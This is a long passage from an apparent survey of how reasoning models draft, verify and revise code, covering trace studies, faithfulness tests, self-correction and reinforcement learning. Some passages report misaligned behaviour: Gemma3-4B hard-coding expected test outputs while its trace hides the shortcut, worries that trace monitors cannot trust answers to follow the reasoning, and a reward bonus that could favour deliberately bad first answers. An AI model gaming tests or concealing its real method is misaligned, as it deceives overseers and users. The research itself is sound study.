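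Even in mathematics, the experiment can't separate the effect of depth from that of the total amount of computation, because the models that wrote out steps also produced far more tokens. The theorems also don't strictly apply at this scale. The result by Chen, Peng and Wu that motivated the study guarantees failure only for prompts of more than 10 to the power of 10³⁴ tokens. The findings fit the idea that written steps supply missing depth, and they are a reason to measure the effect on code for each model.

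### What a working draft leaves to do

The model still writes the final answer from left to right, but if the trace contains a working draft, most of that answer is copying, and attention is well suited to looking up what comes next in an earlier text. Copying can still introduce mistakes, and with an error rate of one in 10,000 tokens, a 400-token program would contain at least one about 4% of the time. When the answer combines parts of several drafts or includes a last-minute change, the difficulties of left-to-right writing return for the parts that are new.

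The simulated Turing machine always finds the latest version of each cell because its designers chose the weights to do so. Training doesn't guarantee this, and the experiments with altered openings have shown that reasoning models can fail to recover from a poor start. In the invented example, a trace without a working draft left the chance of the right first line at 55%. Suppose instead that such a trace contains a broken draft, which the model treats as working, and that this lowers the chance to 5%. Drafting then improves the overall chance of the right first line only if more than about 53% of the traces contain a working draft.

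Every draft also takes tokens. A model that writes k drafts of length L and then a final answer of the same length produces (k + 1)L tokens, compared with L for a direct answer. Each new token also attends to all the earlier ones, so for a prompt of n tokens the number of these comparisons is about

n(k + 1)L + (k + 1)²L² / 2

With a 600-token prompt, a model that writes four 400-token drafts before a final version of the same length writes 2,000 tokens instead of 400, five times as many. It makes about 3.2 million comparisons instead of 320,000, ten times as many, and this ratio approaches 25 as the drafts grow much longer than the prompt. The rest of the network's computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens, so the total computation for a short program is closer to five times as much. Xu and Sato point out that software that stores earlier intermediate results keeps the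 amount of arithmetic for each step small, but reading them back from memory still takes time.

The context window limits redrafting more for large programs. The 256,000-token window in Kolaitis and Sengupta's example has room for 640 versions of a 400-token function but only 12 of a 20,000-token program. A model can save space by redrafting only the part that may be wrong, and a generator that could edit its text in place would not need to repeat the unchanged parts.

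### What training finds

These theorems all concern expressive power, which is whether some set of weights would let a network do the calculation. Merrill and Sabharwal note that their positive results do not imply that a transformer can learn to use its written steps well. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) comes closer to the question of learning. It shows that even a linear next-token predictor, far simpler than a transformer, can approximate any function that a Turing machine computes efficiently, if it trains on examples that spell out the intermediate steps. Malach calls the number of steps these examples need the function's "length complexity". Reinforcement learning that scores only the finished program provides no such worked steps, so the model has to discover useful ones itself.

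UChicago Data Science Institute's *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication* reports that a model trained to multiply with standard fine-tuning got fewer than 1% of the products right. A second model reached 100% after training with written intermediate steps that the researchers gradually removed. The researchers could read running sums from the second model's internal states but not from the first's.

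## What models do in the reasoning phase of a coding task

Researchers who study reasoning traces mostly sort the text into categories and count how often each one occurs. These counts are easier to interpret after seeing one complete trace, so this section begins with a small example.

### One task from first draft to final answer

The trace described here is an invented example, not real model output. The task is to find the length of the shortest contiguous stretch of a list that sums to at least K, where K is positive and the list may contain negative numbers.

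The model restates the task and picks a familiar method, the sliding window. The program extends a stretch of numbers to the right, one at a time, and keeps a running total. Whenever the total reaches K, the program records the stretch's length and drops numbers from the left until the total is below K.

```python
def shortest_stretch(nums, K):
    best, total, left = None, 0, 0
    for right, x in enumerate(nums):
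        total += x
        while total >= K:
            length = right - left + 1
            if best is None or length < best:
                best = length
            total -= nums[left]
            left += 1
    return best
```

The model then works through the draft by hand on the list [5, −10, 3, 4] with K = 7. The running totals are 5, −5, −2 and 2. None of them reaches 7, so the function returns `None`. But 3 + 4 = 7, so the right answer is 2.

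The sliding window relies on the total getting smaller whenever it drops a number, which is guaranteed only if every number is positive. In this list, the window has to drop 5 and −10 before its total can reach 7, but the program drops numbers only after the total has reached K. The model therefore abandons the method, but it was lucky to pick a test that exposed the flaw. The same draft correctly returns 3 on [2, −1, 6], which also contains a negative number, and a model that had checked only that list might have kept the draft.

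The second draft uses prefix sums, which are the totals from the start of the list up to each position. For the test list they are 0, 5, −5, −2 and 2. The sum of any stretch of the list is the difference between two prefix sums, so the task is now to find two prefix sums, as close together in position as possible, where the later is at least K larger than the earlier.

Comparing every pair would be slow for a long list, so the draft keeps a queue of possible starts and removes those that are no longer useful. A start can be removed once it has produced a stretch with a large enough sum, because any later end would only make the stretch longer. It can also be removed if a later position has an equal or smaller prefix sum, because starting there gives a shorter stretch with at least as large a sum.

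```python
from collections import deque

def shortest_stretch(nums, K):
    prefix = [0]
    for x in nums:
        prefix.append(prefix[-1] + x)
    best, starts = None, deque()
    for end, total in enumerate(prefix):
        while starts and total - prefix[starts[0]] >= K:
            length = end - starts.popleft()
            if best is None or length < best:
                best = length
        while starts and prefix[starts[-1]] >= total:
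            starts.pop()
        starts.append(end)
    return best
```

The model checks this draft on the same list. At position 2 the prefix sum is −5, so the function removes both earlier starts from the queue. At position 4 the difference is 2 − (−5) = 7, so the function returns 4 − 2 = 2. The model then copies the second draft into the final answer, which opens with an import of `deque` that the first draft did not need.

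### What real traces contain

Real reasoning traces are long and untidy. *Does More Thinking Pay Off?* (Huang, Pang and colleagues, 2026) shows one that Qwen3-32B produced while writing a function that returns the two closest numbers in a list. The final answer is correct and has 12 lines and 103 tokens. The trace has 7,430 tokens, about 72 times as many.

| Part of the trace | Tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
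| Understanding the task | 1,175 | 16% |
| Selecting a method | 1,496 | 20% |
| Drafting code | 1,541 | 21% |
| Revising code | 2,923 | 39% |
| Writing the solution | 84 | 1% |
| Checking the solution | 211 | 3% |

The model writes the complete function in its reasoning trace, checks it in the final 211 tokens of the trace, and then writes it again as its answer.

To see what is typical, Huang and colleagues divided 104 traces from four open models into 3,943 segments and gave each segment one of six labels. Half the traces came from writing functions and half from fixing bugs in real Python projects.

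| Label | What the text does | Writing functions | Fixing bugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensemaking | Restates the task or clarifies its details | 17.1% | at most 12.0% |
| Diagnosis and localization | Explains a failure or points to the faulty code | 0% | 46.1% |
| Strategy formation | Chooses an implementation or a repair plan | 43.0% | 37.1% |
| Verification | Checks a proposal against examples, edge cases or tests | 34.3% | 4.8% |
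| Revision and repair | Changes an earlier idea, plan or draft after finding a problem | at most 5.6% | at most 12.0% |
| Closure | States that the answer is ready | at most 5.6% | at most 12.0% |

For writing functions, revision and closure together account for 5.6% of segments. For fixing bugs, sensemaking, revision and closure together account for 12.0%.

Revision is the largest part of the single example but a small part of the sample. This may be partly because the researchers excluded traces longer than 3,000 tokens to limit labelling work, and long traces may well contain more revision. The limit would have excluded the example, and it probably excluded more than half of Qwen3-32B's traces on that set of problems, since their median length was about 3,300 tokens. The two breakdowns also use different categories, and one counts tokens while the other counts segments. They therefore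 don't show how much of a typical trace is revision.

The order of the labels shows a loop of planning and checking. In traces for writing functions, planning led to checking 46% of the time, and checking led back to planning 60% of the time. In bug fixing, diagnosis led to a repair plan 80% of the time, and planning led back to diagnosis 59% of the time. The bug-fixing prompts often included a failing test, which gave the model something to diagnose from the start.

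This loop resembles the shortest-stretch example, but in many cases the model may have returned to planning because it had checked one part of its plan and was moving on to the next, not because a check had failed. Changes made after finding a problem have their own label, which was rare in these shorter traces.

The labels also depend on judgement, and the two main annotators agreed on only 69% of segments before discussing them with a third. Huang and colleagues point out that the labels describe the text, not the computation behind it, so a passage that reads like a check does not show that the network performed one internally.

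### Fifteen kinds of reasoning action

In *A Study on Thinking Patterns of Large Reasoning Models in Code Generation*, Halim, Chen and colleagues (2025) offer a finer classification. They collected 1,150 traces from five open models on 230 Python tasks drawn from real projects, and distinguished 15 actions in four phases. The model first gathers requirements from the function's signature and description. It then plans, which can include recalling how a library works, comparing methods and noticing that the request is ambiguous. In the third phase it writes code, either fragments or a complete candidate. In the last, which the researchers call reflection, it may invent test cases, consider alternatives, look for edge cases and flaws, check the style and declare the program finished.

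Nearly all traces went through all four phases, but in about 10% the model went straight from a plan to the final answer without writing any code in the trace. DeepSeek-R1-7B, a small model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, mostly worked straight from requirements to answer. It compared solutions, noted ambiguities, looked for edge cases and explored alternatives in only 15% to 46% of its traces, depending on the action. The other four models did each of these in more than 80% of theirs.

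Inventing test cases was the behavior most strongly associated with correct programs, but the association was weak. Comparing solutions and noticing ambiguity were weakly associated with incorrect ones. Halim and colleagues suggest that models do both more often when a request is unclear, and then fill the gaps with assumptions that may be wrong.

One of their examples of finding a flaw shows why it is hard to judge a revision from the trace alone. The model QwQ-32B was drafting code to check whether a node in a graph has a parent. It rewrote the code on the grounds that a query containing `None` would match only entries whose value is literally `None`. But in rdflib, a widely used Python library for such graphs, `None` in a query matches any value. If the task used rdflib, the original draft was already correct.

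Models also drop drafts for reasons unrelated to errors. *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents* (2026) quotes a trace from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a more recent open model, on a task in the programming language Go. The model had worked out a version using a built-in dictionary type, then wrote, "sync.Map is a bit awkward for counters. Let me reconsider." The run belonged to a condition called "multiple approaches", so the prompt may have encouraged the model to reconsider.

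### Productive and unproductive loops

The shortest-stretch example needed one change of method, but some real traces change course many times without settling. In *Reasoning Patterns for Efficient AI Coding*, Yin, Shi and colleagues (2026) looked for the sequences of actions that separate coherent traces from incoherent ones. They used 3,376 traces from DeepSeek-R1-0528, an updated version of DeepSeek-R1, and from an 8-billion-parameter model distilled from it (trained to imitate its outputs). The tasks were writing programs, debugging, translating code and predicting a program's output. Two other language models labelled the actions in the traces using eight categories, and their labels agreed well with those of human annotators on a sample.

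Each task had a characteristic order of actions. In program-writing tasks, 91.4% of the larger model's traces moved from understanding the problem to designing a solution, planning the implementation and verifying it, though other actions could come in between. Only 17.0% of its traces on the other three tasks contained this sequence. Debugging traces typically moved from a proposed fix to new code and then to a check.

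The researchers also sorted the traces into valid ones, which were consistent and progressed coherently towards a solution, and invalid ones. The first row of the table covers writing programs, and the other two rows cover all four tasks.

| | R1-0528, valid | R1-0528, invalid | 8B model, valid | 8B model, invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens in the trace | 7,102 | 17,163 | 8,598 | 14,925 |
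| Verifying, writing code and auxiliary remarks | 41% | 24% | 33% | 22% |
| Designing, recalling knowledge and commenting on the reasoning | 25% | 39% | 31% | 46% |

Valid and invalid traces also differ in their short sequences of reasoning steps. When the 8B model wrote programs, 46.6% of its valid traces went from verification to implementation planning and back to verification, compared with 19.6% of its invalid ones. Alternating between recalling knowledge and redesigning the solution was more common in invalid traces (56.4%) than in valid ones (15.9%). In debugging, 20.0% of R1-0528's invalid traces went from a check to a new design and then to comments on the reasoning itself, compared with 2.7% of its valid traces.

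Invalid traces were longer and so had more room for any particular loop, which could explain some of their repeated redesign. Length cannot explain why loops through verification were more common in the valid traces. Changing a plan in response to a check therefore seems to differ from changing it again before checking anything.

The label "valid" is the weak point in Yin and colleagues' finding that invalid traces contain more redesign. Three language models judged every trace three times each, and human annotators decided only the cases where the combined confidence was 0.8 or lower. A trace could count as invalid even if it ended in a correct program, and Yin and colleagues list unnecessary detours among the faults such a trace may have. If the judges penalised detours, the finding is partly true by definition. Automatic evaluators also have a poor record of judging reasoning about code.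 *Beyond Output Correctness* (2026) tested three existing evaluators on coding tasks and found them close to random. Of 1,069 misjudgements, 709 gave a high score to incorrect reasoning. Yin and colleagues used a different procedure with several judges, which may be more reliable.

Studies that compare traces by whether the answer was correct avoid this problem. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025) examined 966 traces for problems from the contest site Codeforces. Traces that led to incorrect programs averaged about 607 steps, while those that led to correct programs averaged about 351. Reflective steps did not make up a larger share of the successful traces, and deeper reflection was uncommon overall. *Playing Psychic* (2026) represented traces as trees of thoughts and found that, in tasks such as completing and translating code, the structure of the trees strongly predicted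 whether the answer was correct. These comparisons do not show that long or looping traces cause failure, because a hard problem can produce both a long trace and a wrong program.

### From the draft to the answer

The model has usually settled most of the content of its answer before it begins writing it. *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning* (2026) found that models' confidence, measured from token probabilities, was 3% to 20% higher in the answer than in the reasoning trace.

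*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examined how three small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 use the reasoning trace when writing an answer. The tests covered mathematics and general questions, not code. Certain attention heads, the parts of a transformer that look up earlier tokens, focused on the beginning of the trace as the answer began and moved forward through it as the answer grew. They often stopped near words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which tend to come after a first solution. Sometimes they followed several passages at once, apparently alternative solutions or checks. This could help a model combine good parts of different drafts, but it could also let parts of an abandoned draft into the answer.

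Attention shows how much weight the network gives each token, but not whether the answer depends on that token. Zhang and colleagues tested for dependence by altering the network's internal activity at key reasoning tokens, and found that this could change the final answer. Other researchers edit the text of the reasoning trace instead.

In *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025) took finished traces for multiple-choice questions and added a different conclusion at the end. They either just asserted the new answer or gave a plausible argument for it. Six open models then had to answer, immediately or after writing an explanation.

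The answer stage does some reasoning of its own instead of only reporting the result of the trace. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, explaining before answering changed about 30% of the answers in four of the models, about half in the smallest and 16% in QwQ-32B. The models also often departed from the conclusion that the researchers had altered. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 followed a conclusion backed by an argument 63% of the time when it answered immediately and 43% of the time when it explained first. When the researchers merely asserted the conclusion, the figures were 40% and 17%.

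A model that ignores a false conclusion may be doing the right thing, particularly if the rest of the trace supports another answer. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge this, but they worry that someone monitoring a trace cannot assume the answer will follow from it.

They also inserted misleading steps into the trace, such as a restatement of the question with the answer options relabelled. A response counted as consistent if the model either adopted the new labels and changed its conclusion to match, or explicitly rejected them and kept its original conclusion. The same 32B model responded consistently in 46% of cases when the step read like ordinary reasoning, and in 63% when it read like a revision. Models seem to take more account of a step in their later reasoning when it follows words that signal a change of mind.

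Results for code are harder to interpret. In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) used OpenAI's o3 to write plausible but flawed reasoning for 7,186 problems, including 861 programming tasks. They placed it at the start of twelve open models' reasoning traces and had the models continue. To count as faithful, a model had to keep its reasoning and answer in agreement, or identify the flaw that made it change course. The flawed reasoning also had to change either the conclusion of the model's own reasoning or its answer. Programming had the lowest faithfulness score of the seven kinds of task, at 24%, and legal questions had the highest, at 70%.

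This does not mean that three out of four programs ignored their drafts, because the definition also counts a model as unfaithful if it names the flaw, returns to its original method and writes the same correct program. Cases in which the flawed reasoning changed nothing made up about half of the failures in programming. The study also used a language model to judge the reasoning but public tests to judge the program, so a program that exactly copies a draft with an unnoticed bug could count as departing from its reasoning. Two reviewers who checked a small sample of the flawed reasoning for code agreed on whether it was suitable for only half of the items. About 39% of the breaks in programming tasks came where the model's own reasoning took over from the inserted text, and the rest came at later points between that reasoning and the code.

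*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) provides a clearer case of a program that does not come from the visible reasoning. Researchers used reinforcement learning to train a small model, Gemma3-4B, on programming tasks with visible tests. The model often submitted a lookup table, a program that stores the expected outputs of those tests instead of computing them. Its trace contained only generic remarks about debugging, with no mention of the table. Other training methods made the model write about such shortcuts more often but did not necessarily stop it from using them.

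In ordinary use, though, a trace usually contains enough to write the answer. Huang and colleagues gave the stored traces of four models to Qwen3-32B, with its own reasoning turned off, and asked it to write the programs. On the two sets of function-writing tasks, its accuracy was within 0.6 percentage points of the original models' accuracy. A different model could evidently write about equally good programs from the same drafts, but similar averages do not prove that the programs were the same.

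### Traces that outsiders cannot read

Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The four that Huang and colleagues studied have at most 70 billion parameters. Halim and colleagues excluded OpenAI's o-series because the company did not make the reasoning traces public. OpenAI and Anthropic still hide the full traces of their 2026 models.

*An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs* (2025) is a partial exception. Its 21 annotators assessed whether six models' reasoning on 100 programming tasks was efficient, consistent and complete. The models included OpenAI's o3-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two versions of Google's Gemini. For o3-mini, at least, the annotators presumably worked from something other than the full trace.

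Altering a closed model's trace is even harder. Han and colleagues report that these models' interfaces often verify a signature on the reasoning, which hinders editing. When the researchers instead supplied the flawed reasoning in an ordinary conversation, the models often treated it as the user's writing. Only the developers of the leading closed models can easily test whether the final program follows from the drafts.

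## How models learn to revise their own work

A model that learns by imitating text learns to revise only if the text includes examples of revision, and published writing includes very few. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, note that authors delete the mistakes they find in their articles. Source files similarly contain the code that was kept, not the earlier attempts.

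Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, counted words such as "Wait", "However" and "Hold on" in datasets that developers use to train models after pretraining. In five collections of ordinary requests and answers, the median example contained none. In two large collections of traces from reasoning models, the medians were 30 and 170. Some of the difference must arise because traces are much longer than ordinary answers, and "However" does not always introduce a correction. Still, training only on the ordinary collections would give a model few examples of answers that change course halfway through.

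### Training on deliberate mistakes

Ye and colleagues tested whether corrections in the training text help. They trained language models on computer-generated primary-school word problems, with whole numbers modulo 23 to keep the arithmetic easy. Each solution computes a chain of quantities, many of which depend on earlier ones. The most common mistake was to start on a quantity before computing everything it depends on. Every sentence of a solution begins by naming the quantity it will compute, so the mistake is in the prefix as soon as the model has written the name.

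Ye and colleagues examined the network's internal state just after the model named a quantity, using a probe, which is a small classifier trained on internal activity. Across all quantities, the probe predicted with 99% accuracy whether a quantity was ready to compute, but it detected about 60% of the mistakes the model had just made. The researchers call this signal "regret", and it appeared even though the models were trained only on correct solutions. Their explanation is that naming a quantity turns the model's attention to computing it, which exposes the missing inputs.

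They then used the signal while the model was writing. Whenever the probe detected a mistake, the software deleted the sentence and let the model try again, up to ten times per solution. On problems with 23 operations (the training problems had at most 15), accuracy rose only from 78% to 80%. A perfect detector raised it much more, so the mistakes the probe missed limited the gain. Each retry also starts from the same text that led to the mistake, so only random sampling can make the new sentence different.

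Training on mistakes from the start worked far better. The researchers inserted wrong starts into the training solutions, each followed by a special marker for going back and then the correct step. In the most extreme version, every step had a 50% chance of a wrong start before it. Accuracy on the same problems rose from 78% to about 94%, or 95% when the model was not trained to predict the wrong starts. The models were compared after training on the same number of tokens, so those trained on mistakes had seen fewer problems than those trained on correct solutions.

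Training on text with mistakes still produced models that made few of them. When the training text had wrong starts at a rate of 20%, the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average, because a correct step was still the most likely continuation. Any wrong start stayed in the prefix, as an abandoned draft does in a reasoning trace, and the models learned to continue correctly after it.

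Adding this skill later was harder. Ye and colleagues took models that had trained only on correct solutions and fine-tuned them on the corrected mistakes using LoRA, a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones fixed. Accuracy did not improve significantly, and with the smallest sets of extra weights it fell. Updating all the weights worked, but it took as much computation as training on the mistakes from the start. Correcting errors required much larger changes to the network than detecting them, which required almost none. These results come from artificial arithmetic problems, and the size of the effect for code is unknown.

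### Errors in the model's own text

Tsui's main experiment tests whether models that can correct an error actually do so when it is in their own text. The software inserts the same error either into the user's message or into the answer that the model is writing, and the model continues from there. If it corrects the user's error but not its own, it can't be for lack of knowledge. Tsui calls the gap the self-correction blind spot and measures it as

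1 − P(correct | error in the model's own text) / P(correct | error in the user's message)

Tsui found an average blind spot of 64.5% across 14 open models without a reasoning phase. A model would have a blind spot of that size if it reached the right answer 80% of the time after a user's error but 28.4% of the time after its own. The errors Tsui tested ranged from trivial ones, such as giving 3 as the answer to 1 + 1, to flawed steps in longer mathematical solutions. Tests on logic puzzles and object tracking gave a similar average, but none of the tasks involved programming.

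Appending "Wait" after the error reduced the blind spot by 89.3% on average, without any training. Tsui takes this as evidence that the ability to correct is present but inactive. A simpler explanation may account for part of the effect. The model has to write a reply after a user's error, but it can stop after its own, as it does in the 1 + 1 example. Adding "Wait" makes it unlikely to stop there.

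Tsui took errors that models had made and left uncorrected in their own answers, and presented them as the user's. The models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them, so the 64.5% figure does not mean that models could fix two thirds of the mistakes they normally leave uncorrected. They may not have known enough to catch the rest. Inserted errors are easier in this respect, because the model might never have made them itself.

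Reasoning models had little or no blind spot for errors in their own text. When its own text contained an error, DeepSeek-V3 reached the right answer 57% of the time, or 90% with "Wait" added. DeepSeek-R1-0528, the corresponding reasoning model, reached 91% without the added word. Qwen3-32B, which can answer with or without thinking using the same weights, scored 4.5% without thinking, 79% without thinking but with "Wait" added, and 89% with thinking. These results matter for drafting because a draft in a reasoning trace is also the model's own text.

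A model can shrink its blind spot by imitating traces, without going through reinforcement learning itself. Two Llama models that had learned by imitating 600,000 traces associated with DeepSeek-R1 had blind spots 84% smaller on average than those of the comparison models. Tsui fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA on only 5,306 traces, which reduced its blind spot by 76%. On altered GSM8K problems, its accuracy after making an error of its own rose from at most 3% to 36%.

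This seems to contradict Ye and colleagues' finding that LoRA failed. The results probably differ because Ye and colleagues' models had never been trained on corrections, while Llama had trained on a vast amount of general text and could already correct a user's error. LoRA makes only a small adjustment to a model, which may be enough to activate an existing skill but not to teach a new one.

Tsui also looked for the mechanism in two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. He computed the average difference in internal activity between cases where the error was in the user's turn and cases where it was in the model's own turn. Shifting the activity in the direction of the user's turn made the models correct more of their own errors. "Wait" hardly moved the activity in this direction, so it seems to work in another way.

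### A spectral explanation and its problems

*Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (Petrova and Vejsiu, 2026) proposes a mathematical cause for the blind spot. Let hₜ be the network's internal state at step t. The matrix Jₜ = ∂hₜ/∂hₜ₋₁ describes how a small disturbance in one state changes the next, and F, the product of these matrices over T steps, describes the effect over a whole passage. The spectral radius ρ of F is the largest absolute value among its eigenvalues. When F is applied repeatedly, disturbances die out if ρ is below 1 and can grow if it is above 1. Petrova and Vejsiu claim that the blind spot occurs exactly when ρ is at least 1, because the model's own error then persists and shapes its later predictions until the model treats the error as correct. They report ρ values of 1.31 and 1.22 for two ordinary models with blind spots above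 60%, and 0.81 and 0.74 for two reasoning models with blind spots below 10%.

The theory does not explain why "Wait" works. According to Petrova and Vejsiu, a word triggers correction if its relative effect on the internal state exceeds (1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ). They call this threshold "vacuous" when ρ is 1 or more, and write that such a model first needs reinforcement learning to lower ρ. But in their theory, these are the models that have a blind spot, and "Wait" helped Tsui's models without any training. To reproduce the 89.3% reduction, they use ρ = 0.95, where their theorem predicts no blind spot. The proof also has a gap, because its calculation requires an effect below the threshold while the theorem requires one above it.

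Petrova and Vejsiu also treat the model's own error as a disturbance of its internal state and the user's error as ordinary text, although Tsui inserted both errors as text. The reported link between ρ and the blind spot may still be real, but it would not show which one causes the other. Tsui's training-data explanation has better support, because changing the data changed the blind spot.

### Learning from test results

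Reinforcement learning does not need example texts that contain revisions, but the model must sometimes revise by itself. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that in each step of R1-Zero's training, the model writes 16 responses to each of 32 questions, and each response has its own trace and final answer. The software runs the tests and compares each response's reward with the other rewards for the same question. It then updates the weights to make the tokens of above-average responses more likely and those of below-average responses less likely, with limits on how far the model can change at once.

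The comparison gives each response an advantage,

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose that 4 of the 16 programs pass, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing. Subtracting the mean reward of 0.25 and dividing by the standard deviation gives each passing program an advantage of about 1.7 and each failing one about −0.6. If all 16 pass or all 16 fail, the rewards don't differ, so the model learns nothing from that question.

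The advantage applies to the whole response, including the trace. In the shortest-stretch example, suppose the model began with the sliding window in three of the four passing traces, found the counterexample and switched to prefix sums, but kept the window in most of the failing traces. The update makes every token of those three traces more likely, including the tokens where the model tests its first draft and abandons it. Over thousands of such updates, the model can develop a habit of checking its drafts and switching approaches without anyone having written an example of either.

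The fourth passing trace, which used prefix sums from the start, gets the same advantage as the other three. The reward therefore favours revision only as one of two ways to succeed. Let a be the probability that the first draft is right, f the probability that the model fixes a wrong draft, and b the probability that it spoils a right one. The final program is right with probability

s = a(1 − b) + (1 − a)f

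Suppose a model's first drafts are right 50% of the time, and revision fixes 10% of the wrong drafts but breaks 5% of the right ones. The final score is then 52.5%. Raising first-draft accuracy by ten percentage points increases the score to 61%, while raising the share of wrong drafts fixed by ten points increases it only to 57.5%. If first drafts are right just 10% of the time, the two improvements raise the score by about the same amount. Training can therefore raise the score considerably while teaching little revision, especially on problems that the model often solves at the first attempt.

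### New habits or old ones?

R1-Zero started from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pretrained on text. During reinforcement learning, its pass@1 on AIME 2024, a set of math competition problems, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its traces grew steadily longer, and at one point the word "wait" suddenly became more frequent in its reflections. In a trace from an intermediate version, the model stops partway through its algebra, writes that this is "an aha moment", and starts again from the original equation. DeepSeek-AI says the model developed these habits on its own.

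The paper's appendix weakens this claim. DeepSeek-V3-Base was trained on web pages and e-books, and some of the pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. According to the appendix, the large amount of mathematics and code had also exposed the model to a "significant volume of reasoning trace data". This allowed it to produce plausible candidates, and reinforcement learning could then select the good ones. R1-Zero is therefore good evidence that rewards can greatly strengthen revision, but not that they can create it from nothing.

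Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) examine this dispute with experiments on mathematics in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. Earlier studies they review found that base models already backtrack and check their work, and that they catch up with their trained versions when both get many attempts. On 120 AIME problems, Zhang and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B-Base with a version they had trained by reinforcement learning. Training raised pass@1 from 10.0% to 19.3%, and the average number of times the model wrote "Wait" rose from 0.3 to 5.7 per response.

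With 256 attempts per problem, however, the base model solved 61.6% of the problems and the trained one 61.4%. This suggests that training mostly made the model more reliable at solving problems it could already solve occasionally. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so some successes in 256 attempts may be lucky guesses. For code, a thorough set of tests would make lucky successes much rarer.

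To find where the improvement came from, the researchers let the base model write and substituted the trained model's token only where the two models' first choices differed. About 4% of the tokens came from the trained model, yet the mixed responses recovered 90.5% of the gain. Starting every response with "Alright", the trained model's usual opening, alone recovered 35%. The substituted tokens changed the text that followed, and the mixed responses were almost twice as long as the base model's.

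In successful responses to problems that the base model had failed in all 16 attempts, about 75% of the replacements were ordinary changes of wording, and less than 3% were openings or words of reflection such as "Wait". Inserting "Wait" whenever the model began a new heading right after a formula lowered accuracy from 10.0% to 4.5%.

Tsui's results with "Wait" were the opposite, probably because Tsui added it immediately after a known error. The fixed rule added it whether or not there was an error, so it could interrupt sound reasoning. Zhang and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may make a model better at recognising when its reasoning has gone wrong. For a model of this size, the evidence suggests that reinforcement learning strengthens an existing ability to revise rather than creating one, but this may not hold for leading models, which have had far more training.

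### Rewarding the second attempt

Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) found in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that training can improve the first attempt without teaching revision. Their models answered a problem, were told to correct any error, and answered again. This is self-repair without execution feedback, since the instruction did not reveal whether the first answer was right. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy on MATH problems fell from 52.6% to 41.4% when it revised, because it changed many more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

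Fine-tuning on examples of successful corrections barely helped. The models mostly learned to leave their answers alone, or to correct the kinds of errors in the examples but not the new errors they made themselves. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the second answer raised the accuracy of both answers, but the gap between them did not grow. The model had learned to give its best answer first and then repeat it with little change. On the training problems, this receives as much reward as real correction, and Kumar and colleagues call the result behaviour collapse.

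Their method, SCoRe, prevents it in two stages. The first stage rewards only the second answer and penalises the model for changing its first answers, so that it has to learn to improve on them. The second stage rewards both answers and adds a bonus to the second,

bonus = α (r₂ − r₁)

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards for the two answers and α is a positive constant. The bonus is positive when a wrong answer becomes right, negative when a right one becomes wrong, and zero otherwise. It also creates a risk. If α is greater than 1, as Kumar and colleagues recommend, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 1 + α in total, more than the 2 for two right answers. A model could in principle gain by starting badly, although the training also penalises large departures from its original behaviour.

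On MATH, SCoRe brought Gemini 1.5 Flash to 60.0% on the first answer and 64.4% on the second, so the first answers did not get worse. The results for code come from the older Gemini 1.0 Pro on HumanEval:

| | First program | Second program | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 53.7% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 4.9% |
| After SCoRe | 52.4% | 64.6% | 15.2% | 3.0% |

The last two columns give shares of all the problems. Of the wrong first programs, the model fixed about 17% before training and 32% afterwards. After training, its first programs were slightly worse, so the whole improvement came from revision. The second programs solved only about 20 more of HumanEval's 164 problems than the first.

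*ReflexiCoder* (Jiang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. In training, the model writes a reasoning trace and a program, then a reflection and a revised program, all in one response and without running any code. The reward depends on whether the last program passes, how much the programs improved and how few rounds this took. Jiang and colleagues tested the trained model with and without the instruction to reflect, on contest problems from LiveCodeBench and CodeForces.

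| | Qwen3-8B | Trained, no reflection round | Trained, with reflection round |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 89.0% | 94.5% | 95.7% |
| LiveCodeBench | 37.8% | 52.2% | 54.1% |
| CodeForces | 23.7% | 37.3% | 37.7% |

On LiveCodeBench, the model achieved about 88% of the total gain without the reflection round. The remainder does not measure how many programs reflection repaired, because the two settings used different prompts and may have produced different first programs. On nearly every task in HumanEval and in BigCodeBench, another set of programming problems, the model reflected exactly once. The reward encourages this by requiring at least one round and giving less for each additional one, so the pattern does not show that the model can identify which programs need revision.

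Rewarding improvement between programs seems to have helped even when the model did not use the reflection round. In the same setting, the model scored 52.2% on LiveCodeBench when trained with that part of the reward and 39.2% when trained without it. It may have learned to revise within its reasoning trace instead, or to write better first drafts. Fine-tuning experiments that vary the number of reflections in the training traces can distinguish these possibilities more directly.

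### Reasoning before or after the code

All these methods assume that the reasoning comes before the final program. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought in Code Generation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested this order in supervised training, where a model imitates examples. The researchers separated the reasoning steps from the code in a synthetic dataset. Models that learned to write the code first and explain it afterwards scored 9.86% higher in relative terms, which would raise a score of 50%, for example, to about 55%.

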